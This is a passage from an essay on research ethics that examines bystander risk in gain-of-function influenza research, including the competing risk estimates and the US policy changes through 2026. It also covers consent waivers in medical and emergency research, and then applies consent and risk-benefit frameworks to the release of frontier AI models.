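In *Science* in 2018, Shah and other panel members wrote that existing oversight dealt poorly with bystander risk and with social value that changes with circumstances. They proposed a new mechanism for reviewing both in advance. One of them, Jonathan Kimmelman, had long argued that research ethics neglected bystanders. In *PNAS* the same year, Nir Eyal and colleagues also proposed a procedure for handling risks to nonparticipants.

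A better procedure would put the question to people who know more about epidemics than a typical board does, but they would still need a way to decide how much risk is acceptable. Steel's ratio is one way, since it subtracts harm to bystanders from the benefit to society. But his separate limit on individual risk covers only participants, so a bystander could face a risk that no volunteer would be allowed to accept.

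### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

The bystanders in these cases are mostly a few people close to the volunteers. Gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens could endanger everyone, and it usually involves no human subjects, so no IRB reviews it. (The term also covers many harmless experiments.)

The dispute began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. The teams hoped to help health agencies recognize dangerous strains in nature.

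Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, judged such experiments by the Nuremberg Code. They read the Code as requiring that the benefits offset the risk and that no safer method can achieve the same benefits. The Nuremberg judges were thinking of people inside the experiment, but it is hard to see why people outside it should get less protection.

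Later that year, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk of working with a virulent, transmissible influenza virus:

1. US laboratories handling the most tightly regulated pathogens reported four infections of staff at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
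2. The chance that one infected worker starts a pandemic is between 5% and 60%. Multiplying by 0.2% gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
3. A pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, which is about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths.
4. Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by the number of deaths gives about 1,700 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

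Lipsitch and Inglesby's published range for the last step is 2,000 to 1.4 million. For the third step they print 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The 2 million looks like a slip for 20 million, because a 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths is only 200 expected deaths. (*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, quotes a summary that repeats the 2 million.)

They made a second estimate using records from government laboratories, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year, from which they calculated between 10,000 and 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

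Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed ways it could be wrong. The estimated risk might be too high because laboratories doing this work often take extra precautions, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It might be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other biosafety levels, and because some countries have weaker safety standards than the United States.

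### Fouchier's much lower estimate

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that we can infer little about his laboratory from an average one. His staff used gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, worked in pairs when handling animals, and had been vaccinated against the virus. After any possible exposure, they would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. He estimated that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years. Fouchier disclosed that he worked in this field and held a related patent.

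The table shows how he got there, using his figure of ten people with access to the laboratory.

| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections in the accident record | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | Fewer than 1 in 7,000 | 14 times |
| Cabinets, training and working in pairs | Not counted | 90% fewer infections | 10 times |
| Vaccination | Not counted | 65% fewer infections | 3 times |
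| Antiviral drugs | Not counted | 80% fewer infections | 5 times |
| Virus released by an infected worker | Not reduced | 99% less | 100 times |
| Quarantine | Not counted | 99% less onward spread | 100 times |
| Transmissibility of the altered virus | Same as pandemic influenza | Half | 2 times |
| Chance of spread per year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Less than 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million times |

The two sides' different readings of the accident record explain only a factor of 14 in the gap between their estimates. Fouchier got most of that factor by noting that none of the four infections involved a virus, and the rest by counting only ten workers. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from precautions that Lipsitch and Inglesby left out of their calculation. Three of Fouchier's reductions (10, 100 and 100) together lower his estimate by a factor of 100,000. They are round numbers that nobody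 had measured in his laboratory, and he acknowledged that the size of the first was unknown.

Multiplying the reductions also assumes the precautions fail independently. Antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Fouchier thought unnoticed exposures were unlikely because the staff monitored the equipment closely. But if staff missed one exposure in ten, those two precautions together would reduce the risk about tenfold, not 500-fold.

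Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, preferred the infection rate of 1% per worker-year because it is based on hours spent in the laboratory rather than on the number of people with permission to enter, who may rarely go in. They also questioned what Fouchier could conclude from a record with no viral infections. By a standard statistical rule, zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 2,044, almost as high as the rate they had used. They added that high-containment laboratories in several other countries had reported accidental infections, and that many infections go unreported.

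By the same rule, it would take about three million laboratory-years without an infection to show from experience alone that infections happen less than once per million laboratory-years. Fouchier's estimate therefore has to depend on reasoning about precautions, so errors in that reasoning matter. Lynn Klotz, another critic, challenged the calculation. Fouchier (2015) answered in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* that Klotz had not justified his own numbers scientifically.

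Fouchier was right that precautions matter and that an altered virus might be much less deadly than H5N1. He also pointed out that influenza pandemics arise naturally about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. For a single laboratory, this is true even on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures. But laboratories add to the natural risk, and *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites a count of 14 that were working on such altered bird flu viruses as of 2017. At 0.01% to 0.1% each, they would have a combined 0.14% to 1.4% chance of causing a pandemic each year. If laboratory and natural pandemics were equally deadly, the research would have to prevent between 4% and 42% of natural pandemics to offset the deaths it would be expected to cause.

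### Weighing risks when the estimates are this far apart

A reviewer who is unsure which estimate is right should weight each one by the probability that it is correct and add the results, rather than split the difference or use only the more credible expert's estimate. Suppose a reviewer is 99.9% sure that Fouchier is right and gives a 0.1% chance to the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby's method, about 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year. That 0.1% chance adds about two expected deaths per laboratory-year, while Fouchier's estimate adds at most 0.05, even if a pandemic would kill 1.6 billion people. This reviewer should therefore be concerned mainly about the possibility that Fouchier is wrong.

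This gives a lot of influence to whoever names the highest number. A reviewer can limit that by giving little weight to estimates without evidence, and Lipsitch and Inglesby did have accident records to support theirs. But I don't know of any rule for choosing between a 0.1% doubt and a 0.001% doubt, and the choice changes the answer a hundredfold.

One way around the problem is to ask whether safer research could do the same job, which doesn't require an agreed probability. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that a funder could instead spend the same money on safer influenza research, vaccines or surveillance, and should support these dangerous experiments only if including them does enough extra good to outweigh their extra risk. This is a test of external proportionality, which Steel would leave to funders.

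The answer still depends on disputed benefits. Supporters said the experiments would help health agencies identify dangerous strains early. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that genetic warning signs were unreliable and that nobody had ever identified a pandemic influenza strain in advance. They accepted that only the experiments could prove that H5N1 could be made to spread between ferrets, but saw no sign that this proof had changed anyone's preparations.

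### The Gryphon assessment

The US government tried to settle the matter with a larger study. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired their firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits independently. In its 2016 assessment, the firm modeled accidents numerically, comparing altered pathogens with natural ones, but described the benefits mostly in words.

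*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's estimate that accidents in this type of research in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a global pandemic each year. Even the low end is hundreds of thousands of times higher than Fouchier's figure for his own laboratory. Gryphon also judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents. The paper therefore doubles the estimate, then multiplies it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research happens in the United States, to get a worldwide chance of 0.016% to 0.8% per year.

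Gryphon's work made the most reassuring claims hard to believe, but it couldn't end the dispute. Its risk estimate still spanned a factor of 50, and it didn't measure benefits in the same units as risks, so nobody could calculate a ratio between them. Even a better estimate of the risk wouldn't have shown how much risk the public should accept. Ritterson and Casagrande afterward called for basic research on biosafety, which suggests that much of the evidence they needed didn't exist.

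### From a funding pause to a ban

In October 2014, the government paused new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers with existing or private funding to pause voluntarily. Lipsitch and Inglesby counted 18 affected projects among more than 250 that NIH was funding on these viruses. Opponents of the pause worried about damage to laboratories and careers. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought researchers should wait until there was a credible way to assess the risk.

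The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS adopted a framework for reviewing individual projects before funding them. Reviewers had to find that the potential benefits to society justified the risks, and that no safer, equally effective method was available. This test was close to the Common Rule's, but it was not limited to risks to subjects. In May 2024, the White House issued a broader policy that combined this review with oversight of other research that could be misused.

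That policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated July 20, 2026, and prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research." In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition.

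Research is "dangerous" under the policy if it meets two conditions. It must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or more harmful, or carry a substantial risk of doing so. It must also be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society. If a project might meet this definition, the researcher and a committee at the institution must prepare a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous. A new national review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

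The policy largely avoids the dispute over probabilities. Experts whose estimates of the chance of an escape differ by a factor of millions can often agree on whether an experiment is meant to make a virus more transmissible. An experiment designed to make bird flu spread between mammals meets the first condition no matter how good the laboratory's safety cabinets are. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a longtime critic of such work, reads the policy as banning experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

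The policy still requires some judgment. A footnote requires weighing the potential benefit for medical countermeasures against the potential harm. The policy also defines "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of relevant experts, but gives no number. Experts such as Fouchier and Lipsitch would probably disagree about what is trivial.

A ban also has drawbacks if the danger is smaller than its supporters think. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who favored tighter regulation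 feared the vague wording would create confusion.

The policy gives agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions. The 2025 suspension stays in force until that guidance is finished and the new reviews are running. NIH's biosafety rules now cover work with engineered genetic material, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biohazards. That would strengthen the local biosafety committees, which, unlike IRBs, already consider dangers to people outside the laboratory.

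Neither change fully covers private research. Institutions that take federal life sciences money must report dangerous work they do with other funds, but the policy only encourages companies with no federal funding to follow equivalent procedures. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research. Purely computational work is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern, although the White House plans to form a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI.

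## Deciding what may be done to people who have not consented

Research can put people at risk without their consent, including those who live near a virus laboratory or catch influenza from a study volunteer. Research ethics has few rules for these bystanders, but much more detailed rules for participants who haven't consented, such as young children and unconscious patients.

### Waiving consent

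The Common Rule normally requires researchers to get each subject's informed consent. According to the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations, a review board may waive consent if a study meets five conditions. The study must carry no more than minimal risk, and researchers must be unable in practice to do it without the waiver. If they use records that identify people, the study must be unworkable with anonymous ones. The waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Researchers must also give subjects more information afterward whenever appropriate.

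Suppose researchers plan to study the records of 80,000 patients to learn whether a common blood pressure drug causes gout. Many patients have moved, and the main added risk is that someone leaks the data. A board could waive consent for this study. It couldn't waive consent if the researchers wanted to switch half the patients to a drug with more dangerous side effects, however much the answer would help other people. The Food and Drug Administration adopted a similar exception for minimal-risk trials in *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023).

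A refusal limits a board more than silence does. If researchers asked someone for broad consent to future uses of their data and the person said no, the board can't waive consent for those uses.

Review boards can misjudge whether a study needs a waiver of consent. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* describes a study in 103 intensive care units that used training and a checklist to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters. Infections fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The board at Johns Hopkins University had ruled the study exempt from the regulations, so the researchers did not ask patients or staff for consent. After an anonymous complaint, the federal office that oversees review boards decided the exemption was a mistake and the researchers should have obtained consent from both groups. The researchers stopped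 collecting data. The office later said the study would probably have qualified for a waiver, which suggests the lack of review was a bigger problem than the lack of consent.

The Common Rule has a second consent waiver with no minimal-risk condition, though the risks must still be reasonable. It covers research on public benefit and service programs, such as a test of new rules for housing assistance, if state or local officials run or approve the project and researchers couldn't practicably do it without the waiver. The rule includes no rationale, but a likely one is that officials could change the program for everybody without doing any research, and nobody would expect them to get each person's consent.

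### Children and adults who can't decide

The National Commission had reported a stalemate over research that puts children at more than minimal risk without offering them any benefit. HHS settled the matter in 1983 with a compromise for research it funds. Such research is allowed only if the risk is a minor increase over minimal, the procedures resemble what the children already go through, and the aim is to gain knowledge of vital importance about a disorder or condition that the children have. Researchers could therefore ask children with leukemia to undergo some procedures that they couldn't ask of healthy children.

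If a procedure might directly benefit the child, the limit is much looser. The expected benefit to the child must justify the risk, and the balance of benefit to risk must be at least as good for the child as that of the available alternatives.

Parents give permission in place of the child's consent. One parent's permission can be enough if the risk is minimal or the child may benefit, but both parents must normally permit any other research. Researchers must also seek the agreement of children who are old enough to give it, and not objecting doesn't count as agreeing.

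The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) has a similar rule for anyone unable to give free and informed consent. Researchers may include such people only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or involves only minimal risk and minimal burden. A legal representative decides for them and must consider any preferences and values they have expressed.

The Declaration adds that people who are unconscious or otherwise unable to consent may be studied only if the condition that prevents consent is a necessary characteristic of the group under study. For example, researchers can't choose coma patients to test a hay fever spray merely because those patients can't refuse. If no representative is available to consent for them and the research can't wait, it may go ahead with an ethics committee's approval, but researchers must seek consent to continue as soon as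 possible.

### Emergency research

Some patients need treatment within minutes but can't consent, and no relative is there to consent for them. If researchers could never study these patients, doctors would have to keep using treatments that nobody had tested properly. In 1996, the Food and Drug Administration created an exception to the consent requirement for such research, and HHS issued a matching waiver.

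The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* allows research without consent only if the patients are in a life-threatening situation for which available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Their condition must prevent them from consenting, and there must be too little time to reach a representative before treatment has to begin. Researchers must also have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance and ask for their consent. Animal studies and other evidence must support the possibility that the treatment will directly benefit the patients in the trial.

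The exception to consent has its own version of the reasonable-risk test, in which the board compares the risks with what is known about the patients' condition, the standard treatment and the proposed one. The ordinary test also lets a board count the importance of the knowledge the research may produce, but this version doesn't mention it. Valuable knowledge is a reason to run the trial, but it can't justify risks that are unreasonable for the patients.

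The researchers must also consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and publicly disclose its plans, risks and expected benefits before it starts. An independent committee monitors the data. While there is still time to give the treatment, the researchers must try to find a representative who can consent or, failing that, a family member who can object.

Consultation can be extensive. *Community Consultation and Public Disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* describes preparations for a trial comparing two sedatives for patients who urgently need a breathing tube. Across six sites, staff surveyed 789 patients and family members in hospital waiting rooms and invited more than 200 local groups to meetings. About 92% of those surveyed agreed with running the trial without prior consent or were indifferent to it. This result is favorable, but it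 counts indifference together with support, and the remaining 8% would be about 63 people.

The researchers consult the community and report its responses to the board, but the board alone decides. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* notes that regulators never clearly defined the purpose of consultation. People assume that, among other benefits, it discourages researchers from proposing trials the public would dislike.

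### The PolyHeme trial

The best-known dispute over the emergency exception concerned PolyHeme, a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from human hemoglobin. People who lose a lot of blood can die before they reach a hospital. US ambulances at the time generally stocked saline, which replaces lost fluid but doesn't carry oxygen the way blood does. PolyHeme carries oxygen and is compatible with every blood type.

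Ambulance crews in the trial gave badly injured patients either PolyHeme or saline, chosen at random. Hospitals then gave the saline group blood as needed, but kept the other group on PolyHeme for up to 12 hours after the injury or until a patient had received six units. Staff tried to get consent at the hospital. If they couldn't, the patient stayed in the trial.

In March 2006, Senator Charles Grassley asked the Food and Drug Administration to respond to an attached open letter by the ethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson (Grassley 2006). The ethicists supported emergency research without consent and had no objection to the ambulance stage. But hospitals have blood, the standard treatment for these patients. They argued that blood, despite its risks, was not "unsatisfactory" in the sense the exception requires, so doctors needed consent to withhold it once a patient reached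 a suitable supply.

The ethicists also wondered why the trial simulated 12 hours without blood when ambulances usually reach a hospital in less than one. (The median journey in the trial turned out to be 26 minutes.) A wounded soldier may wait 12 hours for blood, so the ethicists suspected that the design served military needs. If so, injured civilians were exposed to extra risk without their consent for the benefit of soldiers overseas.

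The best defense of the hospital stage was that nobody knew whether PolyHeme or blood was better. The ethicists agreed that nobody knew, and thought this justified a trial in patients who consented. Their objection doesn't depend on PolyHeme being worse, because a patient can be wronged by losing a say over an established treatment even if both options carry the same expected medical risk.

Review boards in 18 states approved the trial, while some other boards refused. Duke Health, which enrolled seven patients, said local residents could opt out in advance by contacting the study site. An opt-out is better than nothing, but few people plan for being shot or hit by a car during a trial in their city.

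People deciding whether to opt out may also have lacked important information. In February 2006, the Wall Street Journal reported on an earlier trial of PolyHeme in elective surgery. As Medical Device Daily summarized the report, ten patients in that trial had heart attacks and two died, while none of the 71 patients who received blood had a heart attack. The newspaper said that Northfield had quietly ended the trial without disclosing the results, but Northfield denied this.

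Northfield announced the results of the emergency trial in December 2006. The Los Angeles Times' *Northfield shares fall on clinical data* reported that 46 of the 349 patients who received PolyHeme died (13.2%), compared with 35 of 363 in the control group (9.6%). A rough 95% confidence interval from those counts runs from one fewer death per 100 patients with PolyHeme to eight more, so the trial didn't show that PolyHeme increased deaths, but it couldn't rule out a large increase. In FDAnews' *DEATHS REPORTED AMONG PATIENTS GIVEN NORTHFIELD'S BLOOD SUBSTITUTE*, Northfield said that 70 patients in the PolyHeme group and 56 in the control group should not have been enrolled. Without them, 10.8% of the PolyHeme group died. The later published analysis gives 11.1%, compared with 9.3% of the control group.

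These totals combine the two stages, so they can't show how many patients died because a hospital withheld blood. The regulator rejected PolyHeme in 2009 after concluding that it raised patients' risk of significant adverse events, and Northfield shut down, according to Chemistry World's *Regulator ruling on artificial blood products causes companies to haemorrhage cash*.

### How much risk other people's benefit can justify

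| People who haven't consented | Risk allowed if they may benefit | Risk allowed if only others benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects under the general US waiver | Minimal | Minimal |
| Children in HHS-funded research | Whatever the expected benefit to the child justifies | Minimal, or slightly more for vital knowledge about the child's own condition |
| People unable to consent, under Helsinki | No fixed limit | Minimal risk and minimal burden |
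| Emergency patients, under the US exception | Reasonable given their condition and the treatments available | None, because the trial must offer a prospect of direct benefit |

In all four cases, social value alone justifies very little added risk to someone who hasn't consented. Consenting adults may take much larger risks for the benefit of strangers, even if there is a limit on those risks. Steel proposes his ratio of total harm to total benefit only for consenting adults, and it would not be enough to approve a study on anyone the table covers.

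Besides the waiver for public programs, the limits have one notable gap. The Secretary of HHS can approve a study on children that fits none of the usual categories, after consulting experts and inviting public comment. The study must offer a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or alleviate a serious problem affecting children, and it must follow sound ethical principles. The regulation sets no maximum risk for these studies. But only the Secretary can give this approval, and the process is public, so a local board can't use it to get around the limits.

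Outside research, drivers and factories impose far more than minimal risk on people who never agreed to it, so a critic of frontier AI can't assume that the medical rule applies to every activity that endangers people.

### When everybody has a veto

Suppose a town of 10,000 people wants to build a plant that disinfects its drinking water with chlorine gas. The plant will prevent disease, but a leak could kill people nearby. If each resident independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing, the chance of everyone agreeing would be about 1 in 22,000.

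The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that informed consent doesn't work for risks that fall on many people at once. If every affected person must agree, one person can block the project however much it would help the others. If the project can go ahead over someone's refusal, he thinks the procedure shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted in Häggström 2025, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*). Medicine mostly avoids this dilemma because a patient can stay out of a trial without stopping anyone else from joining.

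A critic of AI companies could reply that a veto is absurd for a waterworks but sensible for a project that might kill everyone. That is reasonable, but the objection now depends on the size of the risk, and the critic has to explain how large a risk must be before unanimous consent is necessary. The critic also has to answer people who want the project, such as someone with a fatal disease who hopes that AI will speed up a cure and hasn't consented to a ban. Most people think endangering someone is worse than withholding a possible benefit, but the patient's interest still counts.

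### Consent through representatives

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who saw new technology as a social experiment, tried to preserve informed consent by letting representatives give it. Under their proposal, developers must widely publish the information a rational person would need to decide, in a form people can understand. A group representing people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk then consents on their behalf. In the waterworks example, people living next to the plant might have their own representatives, because they would be the first to die in a leak.

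In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), Ibo van de Poel objects that Martin and Schinzinger don't say whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, a single member still has a veto. If a majority is enough, he doubts that this is informed consent, though it may be a good way to respect people's autonomy. He also points out that the information needed for informed consent may not exist. Researchers in a clinical trial usually know the possible effects, even if they don't know how likely each one is, but some effects of a technology with little operating experience may be unknown.

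Van de Poel replaces informed consent with four conditions. The experimental subjects, meaning the people exposed to the technology, must be informed. A democratically legitimate body must approve the experiment. The subjects must be able to influence how the experiment is set up, run and stopped, and they must be able to withdraw. He acknowledges that a majority might sacrifice a few people for the common good. To prevent this, he relies on the subjects' influence and right to withdraw, and on separate conditions that protect vulnerable people, distribute hazards and benefits fairly, and require compensation for irreversible harm.

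The right to withdraw brings back part of the problem. A person can withdraw from using a chatbot by closing an account, but the only way to withdraw from the risk that someone uses a model to attack the local hospital's computers is to stop the model's development or release. For risks like this, a right to withdraw either means very little or gives each person the veto that van de Poel rejects.

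### Agreeing to something nobody can predict

Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can give informed consent to something that nobody can explain or predict. His objection would apply even if companies could ask all eight billion people and everyone said yes.

Medical practice is less strict than that. The Common Rule requires researchers, when appropriate, to warn subjects that a procedure may involve "currently unforeseeable" risks. The men who took TGN1412 could have understood that nobody had taken it before, even though they couldn't have foreseen what it would do to them. Someone who agrees to take part knowing that some of the dangers are unknown has at least consented to that uncertainty.

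However, those volunteers chose for themselves, and a mistake could injure only the few people in the trial. Anyone who agreed to an unpredictable technology on behalf of society would expose other people to a danger, and experts can't agree on how bad it could get. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore strong against a company that treats clicking "I agree" as acceptance of every risk its models create, but weaker as a claim that nobody could ever consent to an uncertain risk.

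A patient has to understand an experimental drug to give informed consent to it, but can refuse it without that understanding. So even if Yampolskiy is right that informed consent to frontier AI is impossible, people can still refuse, and companies aren't excused from asking. Under the medical rules, the impossibility of consent is usually a reason to impose less risk.

### Elections and legislation

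Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, accepts Hansson's dilemma. He concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit engineering projects that affect whole societies, but he thinks AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent." He compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a taxi driver who wants to jump the gap in a bridge that has begun to open, except that the driver asks the passengers first.

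Häggström thinks that companies would need this consent even if their plans succeeded and nobody died, because success would probably upend the labor market and transform the rest of society. Proving a model safe wouldn't show that people wanted the society the company was helping to create.

Häggström says democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was at the center of the campaigns and voters were well informed about it. He wrote in August 2025 that "we have none of this." His paper is dated the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, the model it uses as its main example.

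His standard is demanding because voters rarely choose a government on the basis of one technology, and no country held an election mainly about whether to allow cars or the internet. A more realistic substitute is a law that sets conditions for developing or releasing a model and lets a public body enforce them. Most countries already approve medicines this way. Voters don't consent to each drug, but they can replace the legislators who wrote the rules.

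The 2024 US election is weak evidence that voters consented to a risk of catastrophe from AI, though AI companies might argue that voters made their choice then. Donald Trump won on a platform that promised to repeal his predecessor's executive order on AI, and he repealed it on his first day in office. His victory gives some democratic support to lighter regulation, but AI was a minor issue in the campaign, and Republicans didn't ask voters in their platform to accept a risk of catastrophe. A legislature's failure to pass a law is even weaker evidence of consent, since it may result from deadlock or lobbying.

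Even an ideal American election would leave out about 96% of the people who could be harmed. The paper on cluster trials discusses a smaller version of this problem, which arises when researchers want to test something on an entire community. It notes that some communities have authorities that can legitimately make binding decisions for their members, such as setting taxes or speed limits, but it is often unclear who may speak for a group. No authority can make such decisions for the whole world. Governments could agree on rules by treaty, but many governments don't answer to voters.

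Majority rule also can't justify everything. If 60% of voters approve a project that is likely to kill some of the other 40%, the vote doesn't make the deaths acceptable. The medical rules follow the same principle for parents, who have legitimate authority over their child but can't authorize a highly dangerous experiment that would benefit only other children.

### Hypothetical consent

Perhaps it is acceptable to act without people's consent if they would have agreed when asked. Doctors rely on a similar idea when they treat an unconscious stranger, because nearly everybody would want to be saved. Emergency research extends this idea to treatments that may or may not save the patient.

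The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even if you would have sold me your painting for $100 last Monday, I can't take it today and leave $100 on the table. On this view, the fact that someone would have agreed to an action may be evidence that it is fair or good for them, but it doesn't have the authority of an actual agreement.

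For frontier AI, the answer also depends on whose imagined consent counts. If every actual person would have to consent, some would refuse, and each of them would again have a veto. If only a "reasonable person" would have to consent, someone has to decide how cautious a reasonable person is. Informed people disagree widely about how much risk of human extinction they would accept for the benefits of AI, so each side can imagine a reasonable person who agrees with it. Steel's objection to the ideal social arbiter applies here too, because we cannot find out what this imaginary person would say.

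Emergency research is a more convincing case because researchers rely only briefly on imagining what patients would consent to. They must tell patients or their families about the trial as soon as feasible, and anyone who objects can leave. By contrast, a person who objects to a published AI model can't make the company withdraw it.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson proposes a different standard in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks by others, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. I may drive past your house and put you in some danger because you may drive past mine, and we both benefit from being able to drive. If you don't drive, you may still benefit from ambulances and deliveries. The standard explains why drivers don't need every pedestrian's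 consent, and it still protects people who bear the risks without sharing the benefits.

This standard fits frontier AI better than consent does, because it doesn't give anyone a veto and it applies to people who never use the product. It also identifies some clear failures. More than two billion people don't use the internet. Some may eventually benefit from drugs or crops that AI helps to develop, but for now they have little direct use of these models and no say over the risks. The exchange is hardly mutual either. A few companies can endanger everybody else, who can't put the companies at a comparable risk in return. (It is just as well that they can't.)

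The companies' best answer is that the benefits could be shared very widely, through cheaper medical advice, new treatments and economic growth. If those benefits were large and the risk tiny, the exchange might be good for almost everyone, including people who would have voted against it. But it "works to that person's advantage" only if that person's expected benefits exceed their risks, and the two sides dispute the estimates of both. Hansson's standard therefore still requires a risk-benefit judgment. It is stricter than Steel's ratio because the benefits must outweigh the risks for each affected person as well as for society in total.

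### Public support

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." The signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, treat safety and public approval as separate conditions, as Häggström does.

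The statement doesn't say how anyone would measure buy-in, whose it must be, or how much is enough. Surveys are the obvious way to measure it, and those from 2025 show that Americans are wary:

- The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults in June whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned, and 10% were more excited.
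- Gallup asked 3,128 US adults in April and May to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. The results were 80% for the rules and 9% for speed.
- The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults about superhuman AI. It reported that 64% thought developers should not create it until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never create it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

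The questions measure different things. Pew asked how people feel about AI in daily life, so its result is weak evidence of whether they would accept a small chance of disaster. Gallup's question does include a tradeoff, but "more slowly" is vague, and the answers might change if the question mentioned China getting ahead. The institute's 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would allow superhuman AI after proof of safety, and those groups would disagree if the proof arrived. The institute also campaigns for the position its survey supports, although Gallup, which doesn't, found an even larger majority for caution on its own question.

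Even a perfectly worded survey wouldn't be consent. People who answer a survey aren't authorizing anything, and may have thought about the question for only a few seconds. They can't set conditions or stop the research by changing their minds later. Most of the people at risk are never surveyed. The regulators of emergency research seem to have understood this, since even a 92% result in a waiting-room survey only informs the board's decision, and patients keep the right to leave the trial.

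Surveys are more useful for showing that consent is missing than for showing that it was given. If an AI company claimed that the public had accepted its approach, Gallup's 80% would be good evidence against that claim. Even if 80% had chosen speed, the company couldn't say that the other 20% had agreed to the risk.

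## Judging a frontier AI model by the requirement

Suppose a company wants to release a new frontier model. The Common Rule probably doesn't cover the release, so no IRB will review it, but a board could still follow the steps it uses for a study. It would list the risks the release adds, reduce them, decide which benefits count, and compare the two. The hardest part is finding the numbers. Doctors have counted how often lumbar punctures cause headaches, but there are no past cases from which to estimate the chance that a frontier model kills everyone. The figures below for hypothetical models are therefore assumptions, unless they come from a named source.

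### Three tests, three verdicts

Häggström considers a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on." But each person's risk is only one in a million, less than a third of the highest estimate of the risk from an ordinary car ride. If the chance is 2%, expected deaths rise to 160 million and each person's risk to 1 in 50.

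How much good a model would have to do to make up for that depends on the size of the risk. About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). A model that cut deaths by 1% would offset a one-in-a-million risk in five days, but it would need 258 years to offset a 2% risk.

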